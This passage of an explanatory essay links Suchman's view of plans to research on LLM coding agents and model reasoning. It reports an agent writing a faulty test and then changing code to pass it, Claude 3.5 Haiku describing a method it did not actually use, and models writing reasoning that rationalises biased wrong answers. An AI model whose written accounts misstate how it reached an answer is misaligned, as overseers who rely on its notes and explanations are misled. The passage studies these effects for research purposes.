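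Taking the plan away lowered the success rate of all four agents. The agent running on DeepSeek-R1 had one of the largest drops, though it had followed the plan less closely than the others. A plan can therefore help an agent that doesn't follow it, as Suchman would expect. Repeating the plan also improved results, which suggests that the agents sometimes departed from it because they had lost track of it in a long record of files and error messages.

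Some departures from the plan look sensible. The agent running on GPT-5 mini tended to skip the bug-reproducing test on easy problems, where the description already indicated where to look, and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones. Another model, Devstral-small, reproduced bugs before changing the code even when the plan put that step afterwards.

Following the plan could also be a mistake. Without a plan, each agent fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one, though many of these successes were luck and disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan called for a test for the bug, and the agent wrote a faulty one and then kept changing the code to pass it. Suchman's photocopier users got stuck in much the same way, when the machine held them to a step that no longer made sense.

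These results support the plan-as-resource claim, but an agent that follows its plan may be doing what it learned in training rather than consulting the plan. Even with no plan, Devstral-small mostly followed the standard order, presumably because it had learned that order from examples. The Sokoban experiments avoided this ambiguity by changing the network's own plan partway through a level. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Oota and colleagues changed an agent's written plan partway through a task.

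### When the reasoning comes after the answer

Suchman thought that people also use plans afterwards, to account for what they have done. Anthropic's researchers found a simple case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to add 36 and 59 and traced how it got 95. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The network had not used this method, which is the one schools teach and the one a person would probably describe.

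A model's written account of its reasoning can also come before its answer. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Later work found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. Maar and colleagues compare this to planning a rhyme, because in both cases the model settles on the ending first and then writes what leads up to it. A reader commenting on Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* drew the same comparison with an example in which Claude chose the result of a calculation and then found steps to reach it.

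This goes further than Suchman's point about people. Her photocopier users explained actions they had already taken and that others could see. A model's justification looks like the process that produced the answer, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it was. The same is true of plans. Anyone who read only the plans of Oota and colleagues' agents would often have been wrong about what the agents went on to do.

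Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. Claude could add two numbers without writing anything down, so it didn't need its explanation to get the answer. A model that can plan only seven steps ahead internally can't solve a 20-step path unless it does some of the computation in writing. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that written reasoning tends to reflect how a model reached its answer when the task requires it to reason in writing. If so, an agent's notes are a better guide to its behaviour on hard problems than on easy ones, and they become less informative as models learn to do more without writing.
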